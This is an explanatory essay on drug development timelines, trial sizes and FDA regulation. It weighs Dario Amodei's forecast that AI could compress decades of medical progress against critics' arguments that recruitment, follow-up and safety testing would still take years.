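# Can clinical trials and drug regulation speed up enough for AI to bring cures within a decade?

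## What must a drug pass through before approval, and how long does it take?

A clinical trial is an experiment that tests a medicine in people. Before a company may sell a new drug in the United States, it must run a series of trials and convince the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and works. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that this requirement need not hold medicine back. He expects 50 to 100 years of medical progress within 5 to 10 years of the arrival of "powerful AI". He uses that term for AI that exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can run as millions of copies. He has also suggested that trials might eventually take one year. Critics accept that AI may find better drugs, but companies must still recruit patients, follow them over time and satisfy regulators. Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*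 that AI does not easily speed up any of these steps.

To judge between them, one has to know where the years go.

### From molecule to pharmacy

Once a company has chosen a molecule it hopes will treat a disease, which may already have taken years, it tests the molecule on cells and then on animals. These tests mainly address what FDA's *The Drug Development Process* calls basic questions about safety: whether the drug is safe enough to try on a person, and at what dose to start. Animal tests are an imperfect guide to how a drug will affect people. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* examined 281 therapies first tested in animals more than ten years earlier. Half had reached some kind of human study, and 5% had been approved.

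If the animal results look good, the company files an investigational new drug application (IND) with the FDA. It includes the animal data, the drug's chemistry, the manufacturing process and a plan for the human trials. The FDA decides whether the risk to the first volunteers is acceptable. According to *How Compounding Pharmacies Fill Critical Gaps in Pediatric Drug Development Processes*, human trials can start 30 days after the company files, unless the FDA blocks them with a "clinical hold". An ethics board, called an institutional review board in the US, separately checks whether the plan protects the participants and whether they will understand what they are agreeing to. Teslo considers much of this double review redundant.

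In Phase 1, researchers test whether people tolerate the drug, and at what dose. They generally give rising doses to a small number of healthy volunteers, as *Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung* describes. In Phase 2, they give the drug to people who have the disease and look for early signs of benefit, while continuing to adjust the dose and watch for harm. In Phase 3, they give the chosen dose to a much larger group of patients to find out whether the benefit is real and outweighs the side effects. A trial that provides the main evidence for approval, usually a Phase 3 trial, is called a pivotal trial.

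The company then sends all its data to the FDA and asks for permission to sell the drug. FDA reviewers examine the data and decide whether the drug's benefits justify its risks for the proposed use. Biotility's *Drug development overview* notes that the FDA sometimes requires additional studies at this point, and that some developers then have to decide whether to continue.

Testing continues after approval because no set of trials can reveal everything about a drug's safety. The averages in the table below imply that roughly 2,500 people take part in the trials of one drug before approval, and many of them are in comparison groups that never receive it. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 would probably not appear among them. So the FDA keeps monitoring drugs on the market, and companies often run further trials, known as Phase 4.

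The durations and participant numbers in the table come from Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, a team drawn largely from the US health department. They combined FDA databases, a public trial registry and commercial records covering 2000 to 2018. The months run from the start of one stage to the start of the next, because stages overlap. The older success rates are theirs too, collected from earlier publications. The newer ones, for 2014 to 2023, come from the data firm Citeline, in Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*

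| Stage | Months until the next stage | Participants per trial | Trials per drug | Drugs that move on, older estimate | Drugs that move on, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 31.2 | none | n/a | 68% | no figure |
| Phase 1 | 16.6 | 51 | 2 | 60% | 47% |
| Phase 2 | 27.2 | 235 | 2 | 36% | 28% |
| Phase 3 | 25.9 | 630 | 3 | 66% | 55% |
| FDA review | 16.2 | none | n/a | 88% | 92% |
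| Phase 1 to approval | 85.9 (7.2 years) | | | 12.5% | 6.7% |

These averages cover all kinds of medicine, and the figures vary widely from one field to another. A Phase 3 trial enrols an average of 1,151 people for a heart drug, compared with 233 for a blood-disease drug.

### How much of the time belongs to the FDA

Estimates of how long drug development takes vary widely, often because they cover different stages. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* gives 10 to 15 years for the whole process from idea to pharmacy, including the search for a molecule. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives 7 to 8 years for the "regulatory pipeline" of the FDA and its European counterpart. That figure fits the time from the first human test to approval, which is 7.2 years in the table, and most of that time is spent on trials rather than on officials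 reading files.

Wong, Mooghali and colleagues (2023) found similar results in *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times*, which covers 340 drugs that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2022. Drugs that used none of the FDA's programs for speeding up development took a median of 8.3 years from IND to approval, compared with 7.0 years for those that used at least one. In both groups, the median time to approval was only about a year longer than the median time to submission.

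The FDA aims to complete a standard review in 10 months and a priority review in 6. It reserves priority review for drugs that promise a significant improvement in treating a serious condition. For a new molecule, these periods start after a 60-day check that the application is complete, so the targets come to about 12 and 8 months from submission. A five-year agreement with industry sets these targets until September 2027. RAPS's *PDUFA VIII* reports that the FDA has already proposed its goals for fiscal years 2028 to 2032. Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reported in November that the agency had quietly shelved a pilot scheme for much quicker reviews.

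The average review in the table takes 16.2 months, longer than either target, probably because some applications go back to the company for more work. Review takes up only 19% of the time between the first human test and approval, while the trials and the gaps between them take up the other 81%. If laboratory and animal work is included, the FDA's share falls to 14%. If the FDA could decide on the day an application arrived, the time from first human test to approval would fall from 7.2 years to 5.8.

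The FDA's influence goes beyond the time it spends reading applications, though. It also decides what counts as sufficient evidence, which helps determine how many trials a company runs, how large they are and what they measure. Amodei attributes part of the 7 to 8 years to regulators' "pessimistic assumptions" that most candidates will not work and that even those that do may be unsafe. Some of the 81% therefore results from regulatory choices, but neither dataset shows how much.

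Companies also cause delays themselves. IQVIA, a firm that runs trials for drug makers, found that the median length of clinical development worldwide rose from 8.9 years in 2024 to 10 years in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). IQVIA counts differently from Sertkaya and Wong, so the trend is more informative than the difference between its total and theirs. Enrolling patients took 16.3 months, up from 14.9. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the intervals between trials grew by three months. During these intervals, a company may be deciding whether to continue or arranging staff and hospitals for the next trial. A faster FDA review would not shorten any of this, and Bilodeau (2026), in *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays*, raises a similar doubt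 about the US health department's latest reform plan.

### What a trial measures

A trial's length depends heavily on its endpoint, the outcome it measures. In osteoporosis, a disease that thins the bones, the outcome that matters to patients is a fracture. Most patients will not break a bone in any given year, so a trial that counts fractures has to be large and long. Bone density changes sooner, so a trial can finish earlier if it uses density as a surrogate endpoint, a measure meant to predict fractures. But if a drug made bones denser and no less likely to break, researchers relying on density would wrongly conclude that it prevents fractures.

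Researchers also need a control arm, a group to compare with the people taking the drug. In an osteoporosis trial, this group might take a placebo or an existing medicine instead. Without it, researchers couldn't tell the drug's effect from what would have happened anyway. Finding these participants takes time too. Amodei would like regulators to prepare for synthetic control arms, which replace some or all of these participants with existing patient data or a model.

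The FDA can grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate or early endpoint, and the company runs later trials to confirm the benefit. Adagrasib, a lung-cancer drug, won accelerated approval in 2022 because it shrank tumours, before anyone had shown that it lengthened lives. Its clinical development took 2.9 years, according to *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs*. The median for new rare-disease drugs in the same period was 7.2 years.

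Adagrasib was unusually quick, however. Nineteen other drugs in that analysis had accelerated approval, priority review and at least one other FDA expedited program, and their median was also 7.2 years. Wong and colleagues found a clearer difference in their larger sample: a median of 4.9 years from IND to submission with accelerated approval, compared with 7.2 years for drugs that used no expedited program. The programs may not explain all of that difference, because drugs that qualify are often cancer drugs, for which an early endpoint such as tumour shrinkage is already available.

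### A better chance is not a faster trial

About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Chancellor (2024) traces the familiar 10% success rate to a 2014 article, which put it at 10.4%; Citeline's figure has since fallen to 6.7%. In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) gathered published failure rates going back to 1963 and found that they ranged from about 80% to 91%. They attribute 77% of the failures to biology, meaning that the drug did not work, was unsafe, or behaved badly in the body. Several of these researchers belong to organisations that oppose animal experiments, so their conclusions about animal testing call for care, but the failure rates match those from industry.

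Failures also include drugs that companies abandon as unlikely to earn back their cost, often because a competitor is ahead. Some of the recent decline in success rates may even be a good sign. The share of drugs that get through Phase 1 fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40%. Norstella attributes this partly to the growing use of biological markers, which let companies drop a weak drug before they pay for a large trial.

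AI that designed better molecules could greatly raise the success rate, meaning the probability that a drug turns out to be safe and effective. Whether it would also shorten trials is a separate question, and Teslo's main criticism of Amodei is that he conflates the two. A company could be almost certain that its drug prevents fractures and still have to wait for fractures to happen in the control arm.

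The figures from Sertkaya and colleagues support Teslo's point. About 43% of cancer drugs that enter Phase 3 go on to FDA review, compared with 75% of blood-disease drugs, yet Phase 3 takes about as long in both fields (57.7 months for cancer and 58.3 for blood diseases). Osteoporosis drugs also succeed in Phase 3 far more often than average, but their trials are among the longest. There is also some early evidence from drug programs that used AI. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of these programs at small companies got through Phase 1, well above the rate for comparable programs without AI, while their success rate in Phase 2 was about the same. The sample is small, but over the same period development times across the industry rose back to their longest in a decade.

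A higher success rate would still matter to someone waiting for a cure. At the current 6.7%, about 15 drugs have to enter trials for each one approved, compared with two at a 50% success rate. Failures also delay a cure when researchers need the result of one attempt before they can plan the next. By the averages in the table, a drug that fails at the end of Phase 2 has spent more than three and a half years in human testing. Two such failures in a row would delay the cure by more than seven years, a delay that better drug design could prevent.

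It would not by itself shorten the trials of the drug that finally works. The most likely way for a drug to shorten its own trials is to have a large effect size, meaning that patients do much better on the drug than without it, because researchers need fewer patients to detect a large difference than a small one. Amodei's forecast depends heavily on this possibility.

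## Why does Amodei expect trials to take about a year?

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argues that trials are slow in large part because most new medicines help only a little. The average cancer drug, he writes, extends life by a few months and has significant side effects, so researchers need a huge trial to find out whether it does more good than harm. A drug that worked very well wouldn't need such a large trial and would win approval more easily.

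Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which he says regulators approved in nine months and arguably should have approved in about two. He allows about a year "end-to-end" for a drug with large effects, but he does not claim that an ordinary drug would get through trials that quickly.

Amodei gets from one fast drug to 50 to 100 years of progress by arguing that AI could make the most important discoveries in biology at least ten times as frequent, because a small number of gifted researchers make most of them and often could have made them earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. With more such discoveries, companies could test many treatments at the same time. Some would fail, but at a year per attempt, "a few tries" would fit into 5 to 10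 years. Better animal and cell models, or simulations, might also reduce the number of tries by predicting more accurately what a drug will do in people.

Amodei concedes several limits. Cells take days or weeks to grow, and studies of long-term outcomes in people can take decades. Researchers also have to repeat some experiments a minimum number of times because they cannot deduce the answer. For these reasons he is "very skeptical" that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year. He also admits that if researchers doubled the human lifespan within the 5 to 10 years, they might not know it by then.

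### From fast trials to overloaded regulators

Amodei's one-year estimate comes from his 2024 essay, where it depends on large effects. Teslo quotes him as saying that trials will take one year in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. But in the published transcript, Patel says "suppose it takes a year", while asking why Anthropic does not buy more computing power. Amodei says only that trials will go much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast".

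In the interview, Amodei put more weight on what happens outside the laboratory. He noted that it took a year and a half to get the COVID-19 vaccine out to everyone. He also worried that AI would find drugs faster than regulators could handle them, so the pipeline "will get jammed up".

He developed this worry in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amodei expects AI to produce many more drug candidates, including some for diseases that no one has ever treated successfully and some that belong to entirely new types of therapy. Without reform, he writes, AI will "jam or overload" the system. In 2024 he had relied mainly on large effects and the existing fast routes to approval. Now he also wants regulators to decide in advance what it would take for them to accept an AI prediction in place of a test. He lists six areas where this could apply:

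- how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug, and how the drug acts on the body
- whether a drug is poisonous, which companies now check in more than one animal species
- which dose to use, so that trials need to compare fewer doses
- whether a biomarker, such as a protein in the blood, reliably tracks a disease
- synthetic control arms
- new surrogate endpoints, especially for ageing and for diseases that destroy nerve cells

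Predicting toxicity would mostly save time before the first human trial, while better dose selection and synthetic control arms would reduce how many patients a company has to recruit. Of the items on the list, only biomarkers and surrogate endpoints could greatly shorten how long researchers follow each patient. Amodei does not estimate how many months any of the six would save.

### How many patients a large effect saves

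A standard formula shows how strongly the size of a trial depends on the effect size. Suppose researchers compare two equal groups, one taking the drug and one not, and count how many people in each die within a year. The number of patients they need in each group is roughly:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

p1 is the share of patients who die without the drug, and p2 is the share who die with it. The number 7.85 comes from two conventions. Researchers accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when the drug does nothing, and they want an 80% chance of finding the effect if it is real. The top of the fraction measures how much results vary by chance. The bottom is the square of the difference between the groups, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

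If a drug cuts deaths from 50% to 45%, the fraction is 0.4975 / 0.0025, or 199, and each group needs about 1,560 patients. If it cuts deaths to 10%, the fraction is 0.34 / 0.16, or about 2.1, and 17 patients per group are enough. The table shows how these group sizes affect the length of the trial, assuming it recruits 100 patients a month.

| Deaths within a year on the drug (50% without it) | Patients per group | Months to recruit both groups | Months until the last patient completes a year |
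|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1,560 | 31 | 43 |
| 40% | 385 | 8 | 20 |
| 25% | 55 | 1 | 13 |
| 10% | 17 | less than 1 | 12 |

Amodei is right, then, that a large effect can make a trial much smaller and quicker. In the last row, almost all the remaining time is follow-up, which researchers could also shorten. If the risk of death stayed constant through the year, about 29% of untreated patients and 5% of treated patients would die within six months. A trial that ended then would need about 35 patients per group to detect the difference.

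The example is favourable, though, because half of the untreated patients die within a year. Suppose instead that 2% of untreated patients have a stroke each year, and that a new drug prevents nine out of ten of these strokes. Even with a drug this effective, researchers would need to follow about 520 patients per group for a full year, because most patients would not have had a stroke even without it.

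The formula also covers only benefit, and a larger benefit does not make rare harms easier to find. If none of 17 treated patients has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as one in six. ICH E1, an international guideline that the FDA has adopted, suggests testing long-term drugs for non-life-threatening diseases on about 1,500 people before approval, at least 100 of them for a year.

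Finally, the table describes a single trial. To finish all three phases and the FDA review in a year, a company would have to merge or overlap the phases, and the outcome would have to appear within months.

### How many tries fit into ten years

Amodei's argument has to leave time for some treatments to fail, so it depends on how many times researchers can test a treatment, learn from the result and test a better one. The table below counts complete rounds of testing. The first row uses 7.5 years, the midpoint of Amodei's range for the present system. The last column adds 18 months before each round to design a new drug, about as long as Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to design drugs, needed for its leading candidate.

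| Years per round of human testing | Rounds in 5 years | Rounds in 10 years | Rounds in 10 years, with 18 months of design before each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 4 |

At today's speed, a decade is too short for a second full attempt. If each attempt took three years, a decade would allow two or three, which is arguably "a few tries". Amodei's ten-year timeline could therefore still hold if trials took much longer than he hopes, but his five-year timeline could not.

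The estimate in the first row is slightly too pessimistic, because failed drugs usually stop before Phase 3. But the two Phase 2 failures in the previous section's example, plus one success, still take about 14.5 years in total.

Companies can also test several drugs at the same time. At the current success rate of 6.7%, ten drugs would have about a 50% chance of producing at least one approval if their failures were independent, but often they would not be. If all ten relied on the same wrong idea about what causes the disease, all ten would fail, and researchers would have to start again with a new idea.

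### The COVID-19 vaccines

Amodei's figure of nine months matches the time between the first injection of Moderna's vaccine in a volunteer, in March 2020, and its authorisation in the United States that December. Pfizer and BioNTech took slightly less time. The companies saved much of the usual time by starting their large trials while they were still following volunteers in the small ones.

Pfizer and BioNTech began their large trial in late July and enrolled about 43,500 people. By mid-November they had counted 170 cases of COVID-19, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. The vaccine therefore prevented about 95% of cases, a very large effect. Just under 1% of the placebo group had fallen ill, so by the formula above, about 1,000 people per group would have been enough to show that the vaccine worked. The companies recruited around 20 times as many. The larger trial accumulated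 cases faster and also let researchers look for less common side effects. The virus was spreading fast, too. If infections had been ten times rarer, the same trial would have taken about ten times as long to reach 170 cases.

The FDA also wanted at least half of the participants to have two months of safety follow-up after their last dose. Pfizer's two doses were three weeks apart, so meeting this requirement took nearly three months from the first injection, which alone rules out the two months that Amodei would have preferred. In practice, the requirement delayed Pfizer little. The company announced its first results on 9 November, applied on 20 November and had its authorisation three weeks later.

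Doses were ready at once because the two manufacturers had started production before they knew whether the vaccines worked. If the trials had failed, those doses would have been worthless. The US government had ordered 100 million doses from each manufacturer in the summer.

In December 2020 the FDA gave the vaccines emergency use authorisation, which requires less evidence than full approval, though Amodei says that regulators "approved" them in nine months. Pfizer's vaccine received full approval in August 2021, 16 months after its human trials began, and Moderna's in January 2022, after 22 months. In the meantime, doctors found that both vaccines occasionally caused inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men, which trials of 30,000 and 43,500 people had been too small to reveal. Sixteen months is still far less than the usual 7.2 years, so the precedent is impressive even without the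 emergency rules.

Few other diseases share all of these conditions. Influenza comes close, since many people catch it and researchers know the outcome within days. Aggressive cancers also produce outcomes quickly, but far fewer people have them. Trials for Alzheimer's disease and osteoporosis can draw on plenty of patients but take years to show outcomes. Governments could pay for early production and overlapping trial phases for any disease if they accepted losing the money when a drug failed. Emergency authorisation would be harder to extend, because US law reserves it for threats such as epidemics and biological or chemical attacks. For a serious disease like cancer, the nearest equivalent is accelerated approval.

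### Results from AI-designed drugs

Amodei's case also depends on AI finding drugs with much larger effects. So far there is little evidence from human trials on whether it will. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), no drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, notes that few have reached trials. One that did, Verge Genomics's drug for the nerve disease ALS, did not get past an early trial.

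The best-known candidate is rentosertib, Insilico's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills patients within two to four years of diagnosis. AI identified both the protein to target and the molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that roughly 18 months passed between choosing the protein and choosing the molecule. A Phase 1 trial then tested the drug in 78 healthy people.

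The Phase 2a trial, published in 2025, involved 71 patients at 22 hospitals and clinics in China. Researchers randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, with about 18 people in each group. They measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that it rose an average of 98.4 mL at the highest dose and fell an average of 20.3 mL on placebo. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives about 80 mL as the smallest change that matters to patients.

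That result is promising because existing drugs slow the disease but do not reverse it. But the trial's main purpose was to test safety, and with 18 people in a group, a few unusual patients can shift the average considerably. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether patients live longer. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the drug as safe and tolerable, with rare side effects including liver problems. Two of the four groups took lower doses, and a company might not need to recruit such patients if AI could predict the right dose.

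Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial compares the drug with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. The first patient took the drug in September 2026, and the trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. The trial would therefore take about 37 months, though each patient is treated for only 12 months. Recruiting patients across 47 centres probably accounts for most of the other 25 months. AIAIAI.FYI lists a similar delay for GB-0895, an asthma antibody that Generate Biomedicines says it optimised with AI. Its two Phase 3 trials, of 786 people each, started around January 2026, and the company does not expect to finish recruiting until the first half of 2028.

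Only one drug that might be called AI-discovered, zasocitinib, has reported results from large Phase 3 trials and reached the FDA. It is a pill for psoriasis, which causes scaly patches on the skin. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it by combining physics-based simulation with machine learning, and later sold it to the Japanese company Takeda. The AI label is disputed, and Nimbus's head of research has rejected the description "first AI-approved drug".

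Zasocitinib has a large effect on psoriasis. In its two pivotal trials, 61.3% and 51.9% of patients on the drug had improved their psoriasis score by at least 90% after 16 weeks, compared with 5% and 4% on placebo (Fierce Biotech, *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data*, 2026). In a third trial, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib, an existing pill that blocks the same protein (Campbell, *EADV 2026*, 2026).

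But this is hard to credit to AI. Researchers already knew that blocking the protein worked, and a rival pill from Johnson & Johnson that works differently reached up to 55% on the 90% measure in its own trials. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020 with software far weaker than today's AI, so the drug is poor evidence of what powerful AI could design.

It is more useful as a test of whether large effects lead to short trials. By the formula, about ten patients per group would have been enough to show that zasocitinib beats a placebo, even using the weaker of the two results. But one of the pivotal trials enrolled 1,108 people, according to RTTNews, and Takeda has tested the drug in nearly 3,000. Takeda also wanted to compare the pill with existing treatments, and regulators need to know about its side effects because people may take a psoriasis drug for years.

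pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the FDA has given the drug a faster "priority review" and should decide in mid-March 2027. Takeda announced in December 2025 that both pivotal trials had succeeded, so the wait from then to the FDA's decision should be about 15 months, longer than the year Amodei allows for the whole process.

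## Which parts of a trial would still take years?

Critics of Amodei's forecast expect most AI-designed drugs to face delays like zasocitinib's. Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a project to make trials faster and cheaper, compares the problem to London's housing shortage, where builders know how to put up houses but planning rules hold them back. Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, who develops biological drugs, argue in an article for the Petrie-Flom Center that AI makes it easier to find a promising molecule but does little to shorten the work of proving that it helps patients.

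### Recruiting patients

Companies took a median of 18 months to recruit patients for Phase 3 drug trials that finished between 2016 and 2019, up from 13 months for those that finished between 2008 and 2011 (Brøgger-Mikkelsen, Zibert and colleagues, 2022, *Changes in key recruitment performance metrics from 2008–2019*). The median trial used 64 hospitals and clinics, and each typically enrolled about six people. Newer drugs often suit only a narrow group of patients, so each hospital has few who qualify.

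AI can search medical records for these patients. Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* describes a study, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2025, in which researchers randomly divided 4,476 patients into two groups. In one group, an AI tool read the records and staff checked the patients it flagged as eligible. In the other, staff did all the screening by hand. Over the same period, staff using the AI tool found 458 eligible patients and enrolled 35, while staff screening by hand found 284 and enrolled 19.

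The lead researcher concluded that AI could almost halve the time a trial needs for recruitment. That may be right, but with only 54 enrolments, the true enrolment rate with AI could, allowing for chance, be anything from about 5% higher to three times as high. Three of the researchers own shares in a company called AIwithCare. The heart failure trial was testing a programme to get patients onto established treatments, so recruiting for a new drug might be harder.

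A larger experiment at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston found no benefit. *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression* (Mazor, Farhat and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that read scan reports to detect when a patient's cancer was growing and the treatment was likely to change. The system then emailed the patient's doctor a list of trials that matched the tumour's genes. Among 20,707 patients, 2.20% of the email group joined a trial, compared with 2.03% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI had mostly picked the right moment, since doctors agreed in 83% of survey responses that the patient was about to change treatment or had just done so.

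*From matching to facilitation* (Yaacov, Levi and Peled, 2026) argues from this result that finding eligible patients is no longer the main obstacle. The three work at a cancer centre in Jerusalem and build such tools. They write that explaining a trial and obtaining consent takes 60 to 90 minutes, while a clinic appointment lasts 15 to 20. Patients also turn trials down because of the travel and extra tests, or because they fear being assigned to the control arm. The figures from Mass General Brigham fit this account, since only 8% of the eligible patients in the AI group enrolled, about the same share as in the manual group.

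Yaacov and colleagues suggest that AI could also help with these later steps by booking appointments, checking insurance and writing plain summaries for patients to read before they see the doctor, but they have no trial results showing that this works. Even screening may not get much faster. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* reports that staff with AI support judged eligibility more accurately than staff or AI alone, but did not review records significantly faster.

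The company Formation Bio makes the bolder claim that AI can save up to half of a trial's total time by speeding up recruitment, regulatory filings and other administration. *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma* (Perrigo, 2026) notes that the company does not shorten the period when patients take the drug. In rentosertib's Phase 3 trial, that period is 12 of about 37 months. If AI halved the other 25, the trial would take about two years.

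Money and public interest can probably shorten recruitment more than any other delay. Pfizer and BioNTech filled their huge vaccine trial in less than four months. A drug that had cured most patients in a small trial might also attract volunteers quickly, at least for a disease with no good treatment.

### Replacing the control arm

Companies could also recruit fewer people by using synthetic control arms. The US firm Unlearn trains a model on records of past patients and uses it to predict how each person in a new trial would have done on placebo. Researchers can combine these predictions with a smaller control group, and Swissinfo's *AI’s next pharma challenge* reports that this could cut control arms by around 35%. A trial of 1,000 people with half in the control arm would then need 175 fewer recruits. If recruitment would otherwise take 18 months, this would save about three months, and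 replacing the control arm entirely would save nine.

Comparing a drug's effects only with the records of past patients can also produce the wrong result. Suppose half of the patients in old records died within a year, but only 42% of patients in a new trial would die in that time without the drug, because they are fitter or receive better care. A useless drug would then seem to save eight lives in every 100. Adding more old records would not correct the error, because it comes from a difference between the groups rather than from chance. Random assignment prevents this by making the groups similar on average, even in ways nobody has thought to measure.

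Unlearn's method is safer because it keeps a randomised control group. Dropping that group makes the most sense when the effect is very large. If a drug cut the death rate to 10%, it would hardly matter whether the true rate without the drug was 42% or 50%. A model could predict badly for patients unlike those in its training data, and for many diseases those data are poor or restricted by privacy laws.

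### Waiting for fractures

Osteoporosis is a good test of Teslo's argument because researchers can already predict fairly well which drugs will work. Removing a rat's ovaries causes bone loss much like that after menopause, and drugs that help these rats usually help women too. Teslo puts the Phase 3 success rate at 83.7%. The data firm GlobalData gives 83% for postmenopausal osteoporosis but 67% for osteoporosis in general, according to Pharmaceutical Technology.

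Yet companies are developing few new drugs for the disease. *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*, an Institute for Progress case study that Teslo describes as her own, attributes this to the cost of Phase 3 trials. These trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost from $500 million to more than $1 billion.

They are so large because fractures are rare. Suppose 2.5% of untreated patients break a hip within three years, compared with 1.5% of patients on an existing drug. The formula from the previous section then gives these trial sizes:

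| What the trial compares | Hip fractures within three years | People needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo and a drug as good as the existing one | 2.5% and 1.5% | 6,100 |
| The existing drug and a somewhat better one | 1.5% and 1.0% | 15,500 |
| The existing drug and one that prevents nine in ten fractures | 1.5% and 0.25% | 1,700 |

Mary Bouxsein, a bone researcher at Harvard, warned in 2008 that partly effective drugs were making it harder to test better ones. As the table shows, a trial against an existing drug has to detect a smaller difference between two smaller numbers.

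It also supports Amodei's argument. A drug that prevented nine in ten hip fractures would need a far smaller trial, even against an existing treatment. If fractures occurred at a steady rate, researchers could finish the follow-up in one year by enrolling about 5,300 people. But a bone drug probably couldn't work that well, because fractures also depend on how often people fall.

Teslo considers ageing the extreme case, since a convincing trial might have to follow many people for decades. The trial's size and length would depend partly on the participants' age. If 5% of 80-year-olds die each year and a drug immediately halved that rate, a one-year trial with about 900 people per group could detect the effect. Among 40-year-olds, with a yearly death rate of 0.2%, detecting the same effect in a year would take about 23,500 people per group. A drug that slowed ageing might also prevent few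 deaths in its first year, because much of the damage it prevented would not have become dangerous for decades.

### Finding rare and late harms

If *n* people take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, researchers can be 95% confident that the harm's true rate is below about 3/*n*. This shortcut is called the rule of three. With 3,000 people, the limit is about 1 in 1,000.

To see where the rule comes from, suppose the true rate is 1 in 1,000. Each patient then has a 99.9% chance of avoiding the harm, and the chance that all 3,000 avoid it is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. If the harm were more common, a trial with no cases would be even less likely.

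A large benefit makes a higher rate of harm acceptable, although it doesn't change this calculation. If a drug cuts deaths within a year from 50 to 10 in every 100 patients, regulators might reasonably approve it after a trial too small to rule out a side effect that kills 1 patient in 100. If a drug prevents 1.8 strokes a year in every 100 people, the same side effect could cancel out much of its value.

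The rule also works only if researchers recognise the harm when it happens. That is difficult if the drug causes something common, such as a heart attack, because some patients would have had one anyway. The best-known example is rofecoxib (Vioxx), a Merck painkiller that the FDA approved in 1999. A trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients soon found more heart attacks on rofecoxib than on an older painkiller, naproxen, but Merck argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart.

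Clearer evidence came in 2004 from a trial of about 2,600 people that compared rofecoxib with a placebo. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events affected 46 people on the drug and 26 on placebo, or roughly 1.5% and 0.78% a year. Merck withdrew rofecoxib that September, after more than five years on the market. A trial would have needed about 3,400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference within one year. The first published analysis suggested that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of treatment. Other researchers disputed this, but if the delay was real, a one-year trial would have missed the problem however many people it enrolled.

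Merck later had a similar experience with odanacatib, an osteoporosis drug. According to the Institute for Progress, its development took 12 years and involved more than 16,000 women. The drug met its effectiveness goals, but Merck abandoned it after a further analysis showed a higher risk of stroke.

The FDA could approve drugs sooner and look for such harms afterwards. Epstein and Niazi want monitoring to continue after approval regardless, and AI that searched health records might detect a problem like rofecoxib's much earlier. But patients would face the risk in the meantime, which is easier to justify for a drug that treats a deadly cancer than for a pill that healthy people take for decades to slow ageing.

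### Measuring something sooner

The FDA (2025) now accepts the change in hip bone density after 24 months as a surrogate endpoint in Phase 3 trials of osteoporosis drugs for postmenopausal women, so researchers don't always have to wait for fractures. Trials that count fractures can take two to five years.

*Monte Carlo Resampling Validates Use of Bone Mineral Density Change as Surrogate* (Dufault, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested how small the new trials could be by repeatedly drawing random samples of patients from large past trials. In samples of more than 500 people, bone density led to the same conclusion as fractures at least 90% of the time in nine of the 11 trials that measured spinal fractures, and in all of those that measured hip fractures. The Institute for Progress estimates that trials based on bone density could cost less than $100 million.

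Getting the FDA's agreement took 12 years. Bouxsein and other academics started the project in 2013. Doctors had been measuring bone density since the 1980s, and almost every osteoporosis trial had recorded it, so nobody had to run a new trial. But the results were scattered among about 15 companies, according to *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint*, an announcement from ASBMR, a society of bone researchers. The team had to trace data that had changed hands in mergers and negotiate legal terms with the owners. It finished collecting and analysing the data in 2018, and the FDA process took another seven years. The project raised only about $2 million over the 12 years.

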